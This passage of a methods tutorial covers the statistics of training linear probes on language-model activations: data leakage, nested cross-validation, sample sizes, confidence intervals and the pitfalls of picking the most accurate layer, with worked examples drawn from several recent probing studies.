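Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, asked whether a model's activations reveal when it learned something. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with invented aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in stages, each on facts about a different group of aliases. Then they trained probes to distinguish aliases in an early stage from those in a late one. For each pair of stages, they trained the probe on 80% of the aliases, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged accuracy over five random splits. With six stages, probes distinguished aliases in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy.

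The test aliases were absent from the probe's training data but not from the language model's, since the labels are meaningful only if the model has learned the aliases. Descriptions of data as "held out" should therefore specify which training it was held out from.

Splitting by alias also has no downside here, because each probing experiment uses one question template and so has only one example per alias. If the researchers had pooled their four test templates, each alias would have appeared four times with the same label, and a random split by example would have leaked the labels of many aliases from the training set into the test set.

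They also ran an unusually good check for leakage. They fine-tuned a model on all the stages mixed together from the start, so there was no order to learn, and probe accuracy dropped to 50%. If the probes could have predicted the label from the text of the aliases, accuracy would have stayed above chance.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had a stronger reason to group their data in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave a language model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations at one of them, and trained a nine-way probe at the last token to identify that sentence. Each of their three random seeds has 40 passages, and each passage appears nine times with the vector added at a different sentence, so each seed has 360 trials but only 40 independent texts.

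Rubin and colleagues used five folds and kept all nine versions of a passage in the same fold. They trained each probe on 288 trials and tested it on 72 from other passages. But they drew the sentences from a pool of 100, and half of the passages used an added vector from a list of 19 concepts, so sentences and concepts could recur in different folds. They acknowledge that these scores don't measure accuracy on new sentences or concepts. For a second experiment, they used separate pools of sentences for training and testing.

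| Study | Unit kept on one side of the split | Training and test sets | What can still appear on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | A question with both of its answers | 480 and 120 texts, one split | The ten contrasts; repeated phrases |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | An alias | 80% and 20% of aliases, five random splits | The question template |
| Rubin and colleagues, first experiment | A passage in all nine versions | 288 and 72 trials, five folds | Sentences and concepts |
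| Rubin and colleagues, second experiment | A pool of sentences | 360 and 180 trials per seed | The numbered-list format |

A score can support a claim about new members of whatever the researchers kept separate between training and test data, but not about new versions of anything in the last column.

### Nested cross-validation

So far the layer and the penalty have been fixed. In practice, researchers usually want to choose them, and choosing by test accuracy means the test set has helped to build the probe. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' 99.2% is the highest of 36 test accuracies, all measured on the same 120 texts. No text was in both training and test, but the test texts did pick the layer, so the figure isn't a true held-out accuracy for a probe at the chosen layer. (How large this selection bias might be is a matter for the section on peak layers.)

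Nested cross-validation separates choosing from scoring by putting one cross-validation inside another. For 300 pairs, with 36 layers and five candidate penalties (C = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), there are 180 combinations to choose from:

1. Divide the 300 pairs into five outer folds of 60.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the remaining 240 pairs into four inner folds of 60.
3. For each of the 180 combinations, run a four-fold cross-validation on the inner folds. Each round fits the scaling and the probe on 180 pairs and scores them on 60.
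4. Take the combination with the best average inner score. Refit the scaling and the probe on all 240 pairs.
5. Score that one probe on the outer fold, once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

Each outer fold requires 180 × 4 + 1 = 721 fits, so the full procedure takes 3,605 fits. This is manageable because the language model has to process each text only once, and the fits then run on stored activations with at most 480 examples each.

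Suppose the five outer folds yield 117, 115, 118, 116 and 118 correct answers out of 120 each. The nested estimate is 584 out of 600, or 97.3%. The inner loops may well have chosen different layers, perhaps 26, 22, 29, 26 and 24. The 97.3% is then the expected accuracy of the whole procedure of choosing a layer and a penalty and fitting a probe, not of a probe at layer 26. To get a probe for use, the researcher repeats the selection on all 300 pairs and refits.

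The inner scores should not appear in the results as accuracies, because the best of 180 inner averages is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the best of 36 test scores is.

Ordinary cross-validation is enough if the researcher fixes the layer and penalty in advance, as Gurnee and Tegmark did when they compared models at 60% depth. A curve of accuracy across layers doesn't need nested cross-validation either, as long as nobody reports its maximum as the main result. Using the same folds at every layer helps, so that differences between layers don't come from differences between test sets.

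Replacing the inner loop with a single split takes less computation. For some of their probes, Rubin and colleagues divided 360 training trials into 270 for fitting and 90 for choosing among three penalties, then refitted on all 360 before testing. To choose the layer, they used their seeds as folds, picking the best settings on two seeds and scoring them on the third, until each seed had been held out once. The three scores still aren't independent, because each seed is used to choose the settings for the other two, and the researchers caution against reading their error bars as if the scores were independent. They also say that they chose the fixed setting behind their main results after looking at the full range of results.

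Bates and colleagues also call their method nested cross-validation, but they use the inner loop to estimate the uncertainty of the score rather than to choose settings.

### When the two scores disagree

A careful study might cross-validate on 240 pairs and then test the final probe on the remaining 60. The two numbers will rarely match.

Most small gaps between cross-validated and held-out accuracy are noise. If a probe's true accuracy is 96%, its score on 120 independent texts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so 94% and 98% are both unremarkable. The simplest check is to repeat the procedure with several new splits, keeping pairs together. If the gap keeps changing sign, noise is enough to explain it. The held-out score may also be slightly higher because, with 240 training pairs, the final probe trains on all of them, while each probe in five-fold cross-validation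 trains on 192.

A cross-validated score that is consistently higher than the held-out score is more worrying. One possible cause is leakage between the folds, where related examples fall on both sides of a cross-validation split but not of the final held-out split. If so, regrouping the folds by a larger unit, such as the contrast, should lower the cross-validated score. The gap can also come from reporting the best cross-validated score among many settings, in which case nested cross-validation should close most of it. Even when the two scores agree, they may not be sound, because stock phrases that run through all 300 pairs would inflate both by a similar amount.

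If the researcher used the held-out set to choose the settings, the held-out score is the one that is too high, and a fresh test set would probably give a lower score.

The remaining explanation is a shift, meaning that the held-out examples differ in kind from the training examples. A shift is easiest to recognise when researchers create it on purpose, for example by testing on differently worded data. Rubin and colleagues created one for probes for networks with random weights. On test trials in the usual format, with the strongest alteration, accuracy at the first position after the list was 31.5%, against a chance level of 11.1%. On fresh numbered text, probes with frozen weights scored between 20.6% and 28.9%. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same text, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%. A standard split would not have exposed this dependence on the format,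 because all of its examples have numbers. Removing the numbering also shortened the text, however, so the numbering may not be the only cause. The researchers also point out that the activations may still contain the information in a form these probes can't read.

In the same experiment, Rubin and colleagues ran a control on a pretrained model in which they altered nothing and assigned the target sentences arbitrarily. Chance accuracy was 11.1%, or about 60 of 540 test trials, but the probes got 77 right (14.3%). In a permutation test, the probability of doing at least that well by chance was 1.4%, without correcting for the number of results the researchers had checked. The researchers never found the cause, so they compared the model's other scores with both 14.3% and 11.1%.

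## What can a few hundred labelled examples support?

With a small data set, a probe may have too few training examples to find a good direction, even if the activations contain one. A simpler probe or a stronger penalty can help with this. There may also be too few test examples to measure the probe's accuracy precisely, and only more test examples will fix that. At each layer, the Qwen3-4B study has 480 training texts and 120 test texts.

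### Why training accuracy is uninformative

If three points on a plane don't all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the points labelled "near" from those labelled "far", whichever labels they have. For four points at the corners of a square, a straight line can do this for 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails for the two in which one pair of opposite corners is labelled "near" and the other pair "far".

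Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 extends this count to any number of dimensions. For n points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

separable labellings = 2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. There are 2ⁿ labellings in total, and when n is no larger than d + 1, the formula gives exactly 2ⁿ. The geometry behind it is old: Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

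The 480 training texts in 2,560 dimensions are far below this limit, so for any labelling of them, even a random one, some set of weights fits perfectly. The same is true of all 600 texts together. A training accuracy of 100% would therefore be no evidence that the activations carry temporal information. Even with Rios-Sialer and colleagues' L2 penalty, a probe would fit essentially all of 480 random labels if the 2,560 dimensions were uncorrelated.

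The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. Duplicates break this assumption, and no boundary can separate two identical activations with opposite labels. Duplicates could occur at layer 0 in the Qwen3-4B study if that layer is the embeddings, since two answers with the same final token would then have the same activation.

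As the number of dimensions falls, the share of labellings that a flat boundary can separate drops abruptly from almost all to almost none. For 480 points, the large-sample approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a share of about 97% in 260 dimensions but only about 4% in 220. In 50 dimensions the share is practically zero, so a perfect fit there would be real evidence of a pattern.

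### Finding a good direction from 480 examples

Many directions separate the training texts perfectly, and most of them work badly on new texts. Once their mean is subtracted, 480 activations span at most 479 dimensions. The probe's weights along the remaining 2,081 or more dimensions don't affect any training prediction, so the training labels can't determine them. New texts do vary along those dimensions, so any nonzero weight there would add noise to the predictions. The L2 penalty sets these weights to exactly zero, because nonzero values would increase the penalty without improving the fit to the training data.

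The penalty's effective strength depends on the number of examples, because the ridge formula divides by a term that contains λ/n. A λ of 5 that suits 480 examples is ten times as strong with 48, so a researcher who changes the sample size should choose λ again.

The exact penalty value often matters little. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains probes on 900 examples and varies the penalty from 1 to 100,000. The probes' scores are stable from 10 to 10,000 and decline modestly outside that range. Rios-Sialer and colleagues' setting corresponds to 10 in that study's notation, at the lower edge of the stable range. The comparison is loose because the two studies probe different labels and may scale their inputs differently.

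A mean-difference probe avoids fitting altogether. The researcher only has to estimate two averages, and the errors in them shrink predictably as examples accumulate. Suppose that activations vary equally and independently in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true averages for "near" and "far" are a distance D apart. With n training examples, half in each class, the expected accuracy on new texts is approximately

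accuracy ≈ Φ( D² / (2 × √(D² + 4d/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 4d/n is the noise in the estimated direction. With 2,560 dimensions and 480 examples it is about 21, which is more than D² unless the two averages are at least 4.6 standard deviations apart.

Subtracting the activations for two answers to the same question reduces noise, because whatever the question contributes equally to both cancels out. However, this method ignores correlations between activation dimensions, which logistic regression can use if it has enough data to learn them.

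Mean-difference probes need little computation, so researchers can build many of them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses 480, one for each combination of six data sets and 80 layers, to classify whether a text belongs to a test or to real use. It compares them with random directions drawn from a normal distribution that matches the trained probe's statistics, and with simple classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. These baselines are useful for small samples because they show how much accuracy is possible without a well-estimated direction.

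Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. A probe fitted to the first 50 principal components of the training activations has only 51 parameters. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it avoids the leak that comes from selecting dimensions by how well they separate the classes.

The first components may not carry the label, and in the implicit Qwen3-4B pairs the first two show no sign of it. Keeping only a few components could therefore discard the signal, so the number to keep, like the penalty, should be chosen within the training data.

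### Drawing a learning curve

A learning curve plots test accuracy against the number of training examples. For the Qwen3-4B data, a researcher could draw one as follows:

1. Set aside 60 pairs as a test set.
2. From the other 240 pairs, draw random subsets of 15, 30, 60 and 120 pairs, with 20 draws at each size. Also keep the full 240.
3. For each subset, compute the scaling, choose the penalty by cross-validation within the subset, and fit the probe.
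4. Score every probe on the same 60 test pairs.
5. Plot the average score at each size, with the spread between draws, on an axis where each step doubles the number of pairs.
6. Repeat with other test sets, since a single one could be unusually easy.

If the curve is still rising at 240 pairs, more training data would probably help. If it is flat, the remaining errors are more likely to come from wrong labels, ambiguous texts or activations that don't encode the information linearly.

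The curve should cover several layers, because layers can differ in how many examples they need. The mean-difference formula shows how this difference can mislead. Suppose the averages at layer A are 4 standard deviations apart and the activations vary in all 2,560 dimensions, while at layer B the averages are 3.5 standard deviations apart and the activations vary in just 50 dimensions.

| Training examples | Layer A | Layer B |
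|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 120 | 78.7% | 95.0% |
| 240 | 85.2% | 95.5% |
| 480 | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| 4,800 | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Unlimited | 97.7% | 96.0% |

With 480 examples, layer B scores five points higher, although layer A separates the classes more cleanly. Real activations fall between these extremes, since they vary much more in some directions than in others. Still, any layer curve from a small training set partly measures how easy the direction is to estimate at each layer.

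Curves of this kind cross in real data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* retrains its probes on 10% to 100% of the 900 training examples and scores them by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For Qwen3-4B, a close relative of the model in the time-horizon study, AUC is 0.894 with 90 examples, 0.926 with 225, 0.936 with 450 and 0.948 with 900. The larger Qwen3-14B scores slightly lower with 90 examples (0.882) and slightly higher with 900 (0.957). Differences this small could be noise, but a comparison at a single sample size would have missed the change of order.

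The last doubling of the data, from 450 to 900, raises the score for Qwen3-4B by 0.012. If time horizons behaved similarly, 480 training texts would bring a probe close to its best score. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no learning curve, so this estimate is an extrapolation from another label.

### What happens when training data are scarce

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 two-class data sets, some about time (event ordering, for example), and probed the last token of each prompt in Gemma-2-9B. Their scarce-data experiment used 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples. The test sets stayed large, with at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average, so a poor score at a small training size mostly reflects a poor probe.

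The researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders would help. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of often interpretable features, most of them zero. If a few of these features match the label, a probe should be easier to train on little data. For each data set and training size, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes produced no meaningful average improvement at any training size. Among the ordinary methods, penalised logistic regression was often the best, which supports its use in the Qwen3-4B study.

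Kantamneni and colleagues also varied their tuning method with the amount of data. With two or three examples, they could only pick the settings with the best training score. They used leave-two-out cross-validation for 4 to 12 examples, six-fold cross-validation for 13 to 128, and a single 80/20 split for more than 128. However, they fixed the layer at 20 because ordinary probes did best at that layer when data was plentiful. Someone with only a few dozen examples would have to use them to choose the layer too, and would probably get worse results.

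*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trains probes for persuasion in conversations on roughly 100 examples per class. It reports that training tends to converge within a few epochs (passes through the data) and that a few hundred examples have sufficed in other recent work. Convergence is weak support for the sample size, though, because it means only that the weights have stopped changing much on these examples, and a different set of 200 might produce different weights.

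*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) covers the lower end of the range, with one to ten real positive examples per probe. It also tests adding positives written by GPT-4o mini. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding enough generated examples to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. According to the study, this happens because the probes begin to learn the style of the generated text.

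If the same language model wrote both the training and test time-horizon pairs, a learning curve that keeps rising as pairs are added could reflect better recognition of that model's style.

The same study reports that probes on larger models often need fewer positive examples, although the trend isn't perfectly regular. The figures from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* only partly support this. With 90 examples, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.826 and the one on Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.823, and the gap widens only with more data.

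### How precise is 119 out of 120?

The usual error bar for the layer-26 score extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed accuracy p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives a range of 97.5% to 100.8%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%. For a perfect score, the same method gives an error bar of zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for test sets with fewer than a few hundred examples. The theorem holds for large samples, and they find that the error bars are usually much too short for small ones.

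The Wilson interval is an easy replacement. It contains every true accuracy p₀ for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from p₀ instead of from the observed score. Solving for the two ends gives

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

If a probe classifies 119 of 120 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 95.4% to 99.9%. Its true accuracy could therefore be more than three percentage points below the reported 99.2%.

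| Test examples | Interval if the score is 80% | Interval if the score is 95% | Width at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65.2–89.5% | 83.5–98.6% | 15.1 points |
| 60 | 68.2–88.2% | 86.3–98.3% | 12.0 points |
| 120 | 72.0–86.2% | 89.5–97.7% | 8.2 points |
| 500 | 76.3–83.3% | 92.7–96.6% | 3.9 points |
| 1,500 | 77.9–81.9% | 93.8–96.0% | 2.2 points |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many examples.

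These intervals assume that the test examples are independent, but the 120 texts come in 60 pairs. If errors on related texts tend to occur together, the texts contain less information than their number suggests. A standard correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of related texts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With pairs, the effective size is 60 if the two errors always coincide and 120 if they are unrelated.

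A cautious researcher can count whole pairs, scoring a pair as correct only if the probe gets both answers right. The one wrong text makes one pair wrong, so the score becomes 59 out of 60, or 98.3%, with a Wilson interval from 91.1% to 99.7%. This may be too cautious. A question that pushes the probe towards "near" makes an error on the long-term answer more likely and an error on the near-term answer less likely. The errors within a pair could therefore be negatively correlated, but one error is too few to tell.

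Larger groups could matter more. If each of the ten contrasts contributed 12 test texts, and errors within a contrast had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be 120 / 2.1, or about 57. Keeping pairs together when splitting the data would not prevent this reduction.

The table should be treated as a best case, as evidence from brain imaging suggests, where researchers have long trained linear classifiers on few examples with many dimensions. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated two-class data on which a linear classifier was right 75% of the time, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. Combining simulations with real brain scans, he estimated that the error in cross-validated accuracy falls within ±15 points 90% of the time for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. Binomial sampling error alone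 would give ±7 for 100 examples. Training on a limited sample adds variation, and correlated examples add more.

Accuracy estimates have smaller errors when the accuracy is high. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, Varoquaux's binomial bounds are 85% to 95% with 100 examples and 87% to 92.7% with 300.

He also showed that small samples magnify the effect of analysis choices. He scrambled the labels of a brain-imaging data set so that the true accuracy was 50%, and ran almost 50 common variants of the analysis. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 recording sessions, but reached 71% with only four.

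### Telling two accuracies apart

An interval describes one probe. To compare two, such as the probes at two layers, a researcher should ask in advance how many examples it would take to detect a difference of a given size. The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power, and the usual target is 80%. If each probe has its own independent test set, and the significance threshold is 5%, then

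examples per probe = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. For accuracies of 95% and 97%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0291 = 0.0766, the squared difference is 0.0004, and the answer is about 1,500 examples per layer.

| True accuracies | Test examples per probe |
|---|---|
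| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 80% and 95% | 73 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 |
| 95% and 96% | 6,700 |

With 120 examples per layer, a real difference between 95% and 97% accuracy would reach significance only about 12% of the time. Getting 1,500 test texts from an 80/20 split would take 3,750 pairs, more than twelve times as many as the study used. Scoring both layers on the same texts, as the study did, can reduce the number of texts needed.

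Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured statistical power directly on older models by drawing repeated samples from a large test set and counting how often a significance test detected the difference between two probes. One task was to classify sentences as past or present tense from the activations of BERT, an early language model, or from GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors. The two probes differed by about three points in the largest sample. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this difference reliably, but 4,096 was enough, even though both probes were tested on the same sentences.

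A bigger gap took far less data to detect. On a task of detecting swapped words, BERT beat a deliberately damaged copy of itself by about 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect the difference. On the same task, a logistic regression and a small neural network differed by about one point, and even 16,000 sentences were not enough to tell them apart. The researchers concluded that there might be no real difference between them.

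Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for choosing the size of a training set. A researcher runs a small pilot, then uses a theoretical bound to find how many training examples would keep the error below half the observed gap. For BERT and GloVe, the estimates ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot, while about 16,000 were enough in practice.

The formula also counts too few possible probes. With 769 weights and 2³² possible values for each, there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but the formula uses 769 × 2³². With the correct count, the bound would be too loose to use at any of these sample sizes. The repeated-sampling results don't depend on the bound, so they are the better guide.

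### Claims within reach

A few hundred examples are more than enough to show that a probe beats chance by a wide margin. A probe needs 70 correct answers on 120 texts, or 58%, to score significantly better than chance. The probe at layer 0 gets about 96 right, and the one at layer 26 gets 119. Even if the 120 texts provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, 80% would still be significantly above 50%. The claim that a linear probe can decode the label from these texts is therefore well supported, regardless of which feature of the texts the probe detects.

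Sampling error also can't easily explain the rise in accuracy from about 80% at layer 0 to above 95% in the middle layers, since detecting a gap of that size takes about 73 independent examples per layer.

Claims about particular kinds of text are much weaker. If a contrast such as fix versus build has 12 test texts and the probe gets all of them right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy still extends down to 76%. A test set this small can't show that the probe works equally well on all ten contrasts.

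The test set is also too small to establish a low rate of false alarms, which a monitor would need because most of the texts it reads would be harmless. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm whenever the probe labels a text "long-term". Even if the probe raised no false alarms on the 60 near-term texts in the test set, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The researchers would need about 380 near-term texts without a single false alarm to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 1%.

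## Does the layer with the highest accuracy show where the concept is represented?

If probes do no better than chance in the early layers but improve sharply over the next few, and the same jump appears with new data and new random seeds, something in those next few layers has probably made the information readable. Such a jump is much better evidence of location than a peak, because the position of a peak can depend on one or two test examples.

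### A clear onset: addition

*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) used layer curves to study how LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct adds numbers. Yan trained a probe at each of the 32 layers and averaged the results over five random seeds. The probes read the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 245 + 258 = ", just before the model answers.

One set of probes classified the sum as one of ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, so chance was 10%. Accuracy stayed near chance up to about layer 8, rose slowly until layer 16, then climbed steeply and settled near 100% from layer 19. Accuracy followed the same pattern for four other ranges, up to 900–909. Probes for whether the addition involves a carry began to improve around layer 14 and were also close to 100% accurate by layer 19 for the units, tens and hundreds.

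The sum isn't in the prompt, so the model has to compute it. Probe accuracy rises by about 90 percentage points over a dozen layers, which is far too large a change to be noise. It's reasonable to conclude that the sum becomes linearly readable at the last token between layers 8 and 19.

Yan also proposes that the model processes the structure of the formula first, then carries and sums, then the separate digits of the result, and finally the output. The evidence for this order is weaker. Carries and sums become readable at almost the same layers, so the curves can't show that the model handles carries first. The digit probes reach a stable high accuracy only after layer 28, but the sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their units digit, so the sum probes were already reading that digit at layer 19. The digit data set had 1,000 problems spread over all three-digit sums, while each sum experiment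 had about 4,000 within a narrow range. The digit probes may therefore become accurate later because their task was harder and they had less data.

The carry curves also dip after peaking at layers 18 to 20. Yan suggests that later computation partly obscures the carry information. If so, the peak shows where carries are easiest to read, which may be after the model has computed them. Yan found a similar sequence in Mistral-7B-Instruct, at somewhat different layers, and acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational.

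The time-horizon curve for Qwen3-4B has no such clear onset. Accuracy starts at about 80% and takes 17 layers to rise another 15 points, so a claim about where the concept is represented has to rely mostly on the layer with peak accuracy.

### The best of 19 noisy scores

Layer 26 had the highest score of 36 layers, with 119 correct answers out of 120. Suppose that every layer from 17 to 35 had a true accuracy of exactly 97%, so that no layer was really better than any other. The probability that one particular layer would get at least 119 texts right is

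0.97¹²⁰ + 120 × 0.03 × 0.97¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.026 + 0.096 = 0.122

If the 19 layers made their errors independently, the probability that at least one of them would do this well is

1 − (1 − 0.122)¹⁹ ≈ 0.92

On average, the best layer would get 119.3 texts right, or 99.4%. A peak of 99.2% is therefore about what 19 equally good layers would produce under these assumptions, and it would overstate their true accuracy by more than two points. Each layer's score is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces selection bias, because the highest score is usually above that layer's true accuracy by chance.

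| True accuracy of all 19 layers | One given layer gets at least 119 right | At least one of 19 does, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 96% | 4.5% | 58% |
| 97% | 12% | 92% |
| 98% | 31% | 99.9% |

Errors at different layers are unlikely to be independent, because all the probes are applied to the same texts and neighbouring layers have similar activations. *CogBias* (2026), which probes for cognitive biases, reports cosine similarities above 0.7 between the weights of adjacent probes in layers 35 to 45, but below 0.3 between distant layers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular directions. Two probes that use similar directions on similar activations will tend to fail on the same texts.

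The Qwen3-4B curve suggests that probes at different layers tend to make the same errors. If the probes at 19 layers each had 97% accuracy and erred independently, there would be only about a 4% chance of all of them getting at least 115 right, as the reported plateau implies they did.

Selection bias is smaller when the layers make the same errors. If all 19 layers fail on exactly the same texts, picking the best one has no effect, and the probability of getting at least 119 texts right falls back to 12%. Now suppose that 2% of texts are too ambiguous for any layer to get right, and that each layer independently misses about 1% of the others. Each layer's accuracy is still 97%, but the probability that the best layer gets at least 119 right is about 30%.

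This makes the peak accuracy more believable but adds little evidence about which layer is best. If probes at different layers mostly get the same texts wrong, the few errors they don't share determine which layer scores highest. An easy test set raises accuracy by a similar amount at every layer, so it inflates the best score without changing which layer achieves it.

Two studies measured how much picking the best layer matters. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes for properties of a word's spelling at 12 layers in each of 16 models, with 800 examples per task. They compared the highest accuracy at any layer with the accuracy from choosing each test fold's layer using the other folds. The highest accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the task.

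*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) covers concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment in three models. From three-eighths of the way through the network onwards, AUC varied between layers by at most 0.04. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another changed the results little, but it moved the best layer for sentiment in the LLaMA model from 14 to 16 because of a score difference of 0.002. The peak layer can therefore be close to arbitrary even when its score is almost free of selection bias.

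### Comparing two layers on the same texts

Every layer's probe labels the same 120 texts, so a researcher can compare two layers text by text with McNemar's test. The test ignores texts that both probes get right or both get wrong, because these don't show which layer is more accurate. Let b be the number of texts that only the first layer's probe gets right, and c the number that only the second layer's probe gets right. If the layers are equally accurate, each of these b + c texts is equally likely to count towards b or c. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

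Suppose that layer 26 gets five texts right that another layer gets wrong, and there are none the other way. The probability that five coin tosses all land the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A split of six to none would pass, with p = 0.031.

With a five-to-none split, layer 26 would have 119 correct and the other layer 114, which is exactly 95%. Every layer on the Qwen3-4B plateau scored above 95%, so none differs significantly from layer 26, whichever texts it got wrong. For example, if layer 17 got 115 right, the split is either four to none (p = 0.125) or five to one (p = 0.22).

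Even these p-values are too favourable to layer 26, because the test assumes that someone chose the two layers before seeing the scores. Comparing layer 26 with all 35 others also gives 35 chances of a false positive. A simple correction divides the significance threshold by 35, to 0.0014, so only a split of 11 to none, or one similarly lopsided, would be significant. Any layer with at least 109 correct answers (91%) would then be statistically tied with the best. Layer 0, with about 96 correct, would still be clearly worse.

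A larger test set would help show whether accuracy differs between layers 17 and 26. If, on average, 1 text in 30 is read correctly at layer 26 but not at layer 17, and the reverse never happens, about 240 test texts would give an 80% chance of a significant result. That is twice the current number, and more would be needed if some texts were read correctly only at layer 17.

Harder texts would also help, because near-perfect probes make few errors to compare across layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports an AUC of about 1 at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base on one kind of data. On more mixed data, AUC differed between layers, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias.

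### Why a real peak would still be ambiguous

Even if thousands more test texts confirmed that the probe reads the horizon most accurately at layer 26, the model might have computed the horizon in a much earlier layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes probing as a tool for "representational localization rather than causal responsibility". Even localization is doubtful if it means finding the layer that produced the information.

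The layer with the highest accuracy may not be where the concept is represented, mainly because a signal that one layer writes into the residual stream can stay readable in every later layer. Which of those layers gives the best probe depends partly on what else they add. If the average "near" and "far" activations are 4 units apart along the probe's direction and the spread within each group is 1 unit, the best possible accuracy is Φ(4/2) = 97.7%. If later layers reduce the spread to 0.85 units, it rises to 99.1%, even though the averages are still 4 units apart.

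Acharya and colleagues studied spelling because a word's last letter is the same regardless of the prompt. They first probed the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence with no question. Some letters are easy to guess from a word's length or its set of letters, so they counted only accuracy above what such clues allow. For the last letter, 73% of this extra accuracy was already present in the token embeddings, so most of the information was available before the first layer. Later layers improved the readout.

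They also probed the last token of a prompt that asked for the letter. Accuracy there had a bump about 10% of the way through the network and rose again in the later half, much more in bigger models. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the probe at this position ended up more accurate than the one at the word itself (0.434 above the baseline, against 0.344). Acharya and colleagues say their measurements can't show whether the late gain comes from new computation, from combining the word's tokens, or from a format that suits a linear probe better. Reporting only the most accurate layer would have hidden both the early bump and the information in the embeddings.

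The examples can also create a peak in accuracy. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) warns that the most accurate layer may simply be the one where surface differences between the contrasting texts are greatest. It describes the choice of layer in much probing work as "often ad hoc".

Differences in accuracy between layers may also partly reflect how well the penalty setting suits each layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the same setting at every layer. Their rescaling stops the penalty from being weaker in later layers, where activations are usually larger, but the best setting also depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate, which rescaling doesn't equalise. Choosing the penalty separately at each layer, using only training data, would make the comparison fairer.

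Researchers can also try to measure what each layer adds. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the update,

update at layer L = output of layer L − input of layer L

which leaves out much of what earlier layers have written. If a probe can read the horizon from this update, the layer is writing something related to the horizon. It could still be repeating information that it read from the stream, so a high score doesn't prove that the horizon first appeared there.

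Conditional probing measures how much an activation improves prediction beyond a baseline such as the first layer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that adjacent layers are expected to be redundant. It tested two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and detection scores peaked at layer 23 in both. The smaller model's peak score was 0.726, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Giving a probe three adjacent layers instead of two improved its score by less than the width of the interval. The shared peak is some reason to look near layer 23, but the study has only one measurement per model and can't single out that layer.

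### The effect of token position

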